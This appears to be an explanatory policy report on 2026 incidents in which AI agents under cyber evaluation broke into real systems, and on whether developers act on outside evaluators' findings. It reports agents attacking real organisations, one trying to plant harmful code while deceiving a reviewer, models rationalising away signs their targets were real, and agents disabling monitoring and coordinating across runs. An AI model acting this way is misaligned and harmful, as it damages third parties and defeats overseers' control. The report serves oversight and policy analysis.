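The attack on Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the outside investigation. Anthropic then searched its own records, and within two weeks other incidents had come to light.

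| | When | Who ran the test environment | Did the testers intend internet access? | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | July | OpenAI | No | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models | From April; found on 24 July | Irregular, a security company | No | Three organisations |
| OpenAI's models | Reported to OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular | No | The owner of a website |
| Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 25 to 28 July | UK AISI | Yes | GitHub users, including the maintainer of a software project |

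Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

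Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but testers run thousands of simulations for each model. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 19% chance of at least one break-in. The actual risk varies more between batches, because four of the six runs used the same exercise, and a batch containing a faulty exercise is much more likely to lead to a break-in.

Irregular and Anthropic share the blame for these incidents. Irregular's environment had live internet access by mistake, and Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had none. Neither company checked the connection carefully enough, and Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the contractor's staff had invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. Models from several of Irregular's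 customers attacked that site.

OpenAI (2026) was one of those customers. Meta soon joined the companies with such incidents, as Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reported, and Google also disclosed a breach. Irregular says every disclosure after Anthropic's refers to the same issue, so counting announcements would exaggerate the number of separate failures. But Irregular's account focuses on one exercise, while Anthropic describes three, each with a different fictional target.

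UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in its own test environment so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

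Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may overstate the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent: one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. UK AISI stopped everything within about an hour of its security alert, three days after the behaviour began on 25 July.

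In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed poor operational security but also cited two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their internet access was real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The later explanation fits the facts better, because an open connection explains how a model could reach a real company but not why Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised this, though three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

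### Stricter rules for testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external ones, so the halt lasted less than six weeks. It now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check before each one that the environment is sealed.
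- Confirm that the exercise has a solution within the rules.
- State in the instructions which systems and actions are off limits.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

The second practice matters for security because agents that can't solve a task the intended way tend to look for another, so broken exercises make a test more dangerous as well as less accurate. UK AISI also found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution.

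Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that cutting off access makes some tests unrealistic, so a model might look less capable than it is. Testers can supply tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the model would have looked for. UK AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access, and is building controls that let agents reach only certain parts of the network. Anthropic also allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

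On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testers within weeks. The review would cover requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, how tests are isolated, how logins are handled, monitoring, and when to stop a run. The list is sensible, but the announcement itself did not set any new limits.

The ten voluntary practices that US agencies published on 16 October apply to evaluators as well as developers. According to National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit rules, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If hidden text in a document told the agent to attack, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

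The definition covers far more than the incidents California requires developers to report, because it doesn't depend on deaths or a billion dollars of damage. UK AISI's worst case would probably count even though the reviewer stopped it. Although they can't require it, the agencies advise testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, to warn anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and to check their new controls before restarting, for example by replaying the incident.

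### When security is a reason to refuse

Developers have good security reasons to keep weights on their own servers and to limit who can use a model without safeguards. LLaMA shows that a company may not be able to undo a leak, and METR's experience shows that attackers target evaluators. Incidents can also have legal consequences. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

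But the summer's incidents give little reason to keep evaluators away from a company's records and staff. The danger came from agents that could both hack and reach the internet, and an evaluator who reads test logs or interviews an engineer doesn't create it. Keeping independent evaluators out would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test, or the break-ins from Irregular's environment, since the developers had chosen Irregular. It would have prevented UK AISI's incident, but tighter network controls would have prevented that too.

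Companies can also cite "security" to protect ordinary commercial secrets. In its September principles for outside assessment, OpenAI promises access in proportion to legal, security and intellectual property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets it withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The last condition is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld information that Apollo has never seen.

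A company could make its refusals easier to judge by naming the specific risk and explaining why the available protections wouldn't be enough. The threat of theft would be a convincing reason for the invented developer to refuse to put its weights on an evaluator's laptop, but the developer would need a better reason to stop the same evaluator from reading the log with the 19 on a company computer under supervision.

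The first recommendation on RUSI's page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Taken literally, this would rule out even sensible limits. Still, the advice is notable because a developer paid for the project and other developers took part.

Giving outside testers more time can sometimes make a test safer. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. With another week, it could test a model more thoroughly and check beforehand that the internet connection was off.

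## Whether findings change what companies do

Suppose outside testers find in August that the invented developer's model can solve 19 of the 40 hacking exercises, and tell the company three weeks before the September release. The company could train the model to refuse more requests, add a filter, postpone the release, or publish the score and release the model anyway, but it can't patch a skill the way it would patch a bug. It could also take no action visible to outsiders. Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of tests and fixes before a developer decides on a release. The developer makes that decision alone unless a government steps in.

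### The Belfer study

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which counts how often companies visibly respond to outsiders' findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept 211 that gave evidence of a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

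The researchers then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific mitigations in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly credit the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

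The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on without saying so. If the invented developer strengthened its filters the day after hearing about the 19 and told nobody, the study would record no response. The same would happen if it announced the new filters without mentioning the testers. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be about 57% ((25 + 77) ÷ 179) instead of 14%, and nobody outside the companies would know.

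The rule about credit is strict, but under a looser one, evaluators would get credit for improvements that companies had already planned. Companies change their safeguards all the time, so some improvement will follow almost any published finding.

The study could also make companies look better than they are, because a company can document a fix that doesn't work. The sample contains only published findings, but evaluators report many problems privately. Companies may be more likely to act on private reports, since testers can explain the problem directly to the engineers, or less likely, since nobody else will notice if they don't.

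### What happened after five findings

The public record is detailed enough to follow a few findings from discovery to response. The last row of the table is included for comparison, because the company found that problem itself.

| Who found the problem | Product | Before or after release | What followed | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (the US institute's name until recently), 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | After | A fix within one business day | OpenAI |
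| UK AISI, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Before and after | Stronger safeguards | UK AISI, during repeated tests |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Before | Changed safeguards, then release | OpenAI and testers it recruited |
| Amazon researchers, 2026 | Fable 5 | After | A government order, withdrawal and a new filter | CAISI |
| OpenAI's own staff, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Before | OpenAI shelved the release | Not reported |

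CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

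This was probably an easy case, because the flaws were in software, the repair was quick, and no launch depended on it. UK AISI's work on biological misuse required more from OpenAI. The company says it corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering its moderation system, changed how it enforced some policies, and retrained some of its filters. It also tested its monitoring against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found. These are specific improvements, but OpenAI's account mentions no delay to either ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

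Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed this. However, according to Transformer, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so it couldn't confirm that the weakness was gone when the model was released. The new safeguards may well have been sound, and OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts.

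Outside findings sometimes lead companies to disclose problems they had kept quiet about. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

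### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already on sale. The US government then issued an export control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern.

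Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In the demonstration it had seen, Fable 5 identified a few simple software flaws that were already known. The government and Anthropic then investigated together for two weeks. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and even the much smaller Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

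Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, although customers had already complained that the model refused too much. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that this time an outside body, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards.

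Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a good deal to lose by reporting the problem. Because Amazon is an investor and not an independent evaluator, the case provides little evidence of what would happen if METR or Apollo Research found something similar.

UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked across many requests, and OpenAI released the model after making its own repairs. Government and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, yet a narrower one led to its removal from the market. The severity of the findings doesn't seem to explain the different outcomes. The difference was that in Fable 5's case, a government with the power to act did so. Politics may also have played a part, since Trump had called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company".

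### No documented case of a blocked release

There appears to be no documented case of a finding by a government institute or an independent evaluator delaying or blocking the first release of a frontier model. Fable 5 was already on sale. The White House held back the general release of GPT-5.6 that month, and Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. But Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites no particular test result. It attributes the decision to general concern about cyber risk, and partly to officials wanting time to finish their testing framework.

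A delay could have happened without the public knowing. Companies rarely announce release dates far in advance, so the invented developer could move its launch from 10 September to 1 October because of the 19 without explaining why. Evaluators bound by confidentiality couldn't explain it either.

A company can stop a release late in its preparations. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) also attributed the delay to safety concerns.

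Neither account credits an outside evaluator. Outside pressure may have contributed, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had just disclosed that its models had interacted unexpectedly with government websites. This gave it more to lose from another accident. But that pressure came from publicity about incidents and should not be counted as a success for outside testing.

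### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit relies on older, general law instead of SB 53, whose definition of a critical incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The other is that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, which in California means harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value. Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely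 foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

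California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. It also wants the defendants to return money or property obtained through unfair competition, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and surrendering profits might cost the defendants far more. The testing order could matter most, but a judge would have to decide what safe testing means, and evaluators haven't agreed on a standard.

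OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other companies' agents have also escaped from tests, but that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were false.

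The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta alleges in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) takes that passage from the trade site CyberScoop. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the state. No court has ruled on any of this.

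Evaluators' findings may have influenced the case, although no evaluator is a party to it. The complaint puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the same figure as in METR and Redwood's investigation. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Cautious lawyers at other companies might now prefer to publish less, but that would also carry risk, because the complaint treats OpenAI's lack of transparency as a wrong.

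### The federal inquiry and the record of penalties

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties.

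In October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source quoted by Axios, says they cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. Those requests fit a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told the public with what it knew. If the invented developer had advertised its model as unable to help with attacks, the log showing the 19 would be the kind of document investigators would request.

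At the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership of the industry than with regulation. A critic could fairly ask how far the inquiry will go, though none of this means it will fail.

A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's office. A separate group of eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users.

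No penalty for a transparency failure under SB 53, the EU AI Act or any other law appears in the coverage of these cases. There may well have been none by early December 2026, though the coverage is only weak evidence of that. Even if there were none, that would be little guide to how strictly officials will enforce the laws. California's duties were less than a year old, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, and New York's law had not taken effect. Investigations of this kind often take longer than that.

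### Why findings may have little effect

Late access is one plausible reason why a company might not act on a finding. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. The GPT-5.5 case fits this explanation, since UK AISI might have confirmed or rejected the repair with more time on the final version. But late access can't explain why a company would ignore a finding about a model it already sells and could still repair.

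Companies also rarely commit in advance to a particular response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. If the invented developer's framework required stronger filters before release for any score above 15, the score of 19 would oblige the developer to add them. Without such a rule, its executives could look at the 19, consider the launch date and decide that the existing filters were enough. One critic, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, doesn't expect even companies' own results to change their decisions much, and calls their frameworks weak or vague. Governments have the same problem. Hashim supported the White House's intervention over GPT-5.6 but complained that officials had no defined standard for a safe release.

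Evaluators can't force companies to act, which seems to matter most when acting would be expensive. CAISI couldn't order OpenAI to do anything, but OpenAI still fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day. Withdrawing a model is much more expensive, and Anthropic did that only when a government ordered it to.

Competition raises those costs. Fable 5's new filter blocks some legitimate work, and programmers who are blocked too often can switch to a rival. Bonta makes a harsher version of this argument, blaming a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, but he has yet to prove it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because the company gave up a planned release while its competitors kept selling their models.

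These explanations can all be true at once. A company facing a strong rival will be more tempted to dismiss a late finding, and vague thresholds make that easier.

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that evaluators influence companies in private. UK AISI's work in 2025 is good evidence for this, since the public learned what OpenAI had fixed only because the company chose to write about it that September. Otherwise, the Belfer researchers could not have counted those fixes. Evaluators may also have an effect before testing begins, if engineers fix problems they expect an outsider to find.

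But a company can give this reply whenever it has no public response to show, and it chooses which private exchanges to publicise. OpenAI had much more reason to describe a flaw that it fixed in one business day than it would have had to describe a warning that it rejected.

### A record that could settle the question

Casper and his co-authors suggest formal procedures for responding to findings and for verifying repairs, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance. A register of serious findings would be a useful start. For the 19, it would need to record:

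- when the testers reported the score, and which version they had tested
- whether the company had set a limit in advance, and whether the score crossed it
- the planned release date before the report, and the actual one
- what the company changed, or why it decided to change nothing
- whether the original testers repeated the exercises afterwards, and with what result

The planned release date would have to go into the register before the testers reported. Otherwise the company could later misstate whether it had delayed the release.

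With enough entries, the register could help researchers tell the competing explanations apart. Suppose it held 100 serious findings, half delivered at least a month before release and half later. Late access would look like a large part of the problem if companies had repaired 40 of the 50 early findings before release and only 10 of the 50 late ones, but not if they had repaired about the same number of each. Researchers would have to compare findings of similar severity, because testers may need longer to discover the problems that are hardest to fix.

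If thresholds matter, companies should act more often on scores that cross a limit they had written down than on equally worrying scores with no such limit. If power matters, the same company should respond more fully to the European Commission than to an evaluator it invited. If competition matters, companies should respond more weakly in the weeks after a rival's launch, or when a repair would annoy customers. If evaluators influence companies mostly in private, the register should contain many successful repairs that never appeared in a blog post or a system card.

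To avoid helping attackers, much of the register could stay confidential until the company had fixed the weakness. American air accident investigators already work similarly. They can't order an airline or a regulator to change anything, but they publish their recommendations and track the responses, and the Department of Transportation has to answer those addressed to it within 90 days. Under such a rule, an AI developer could reject a finding and still release its model, but it would have to explain the rejection in writing.
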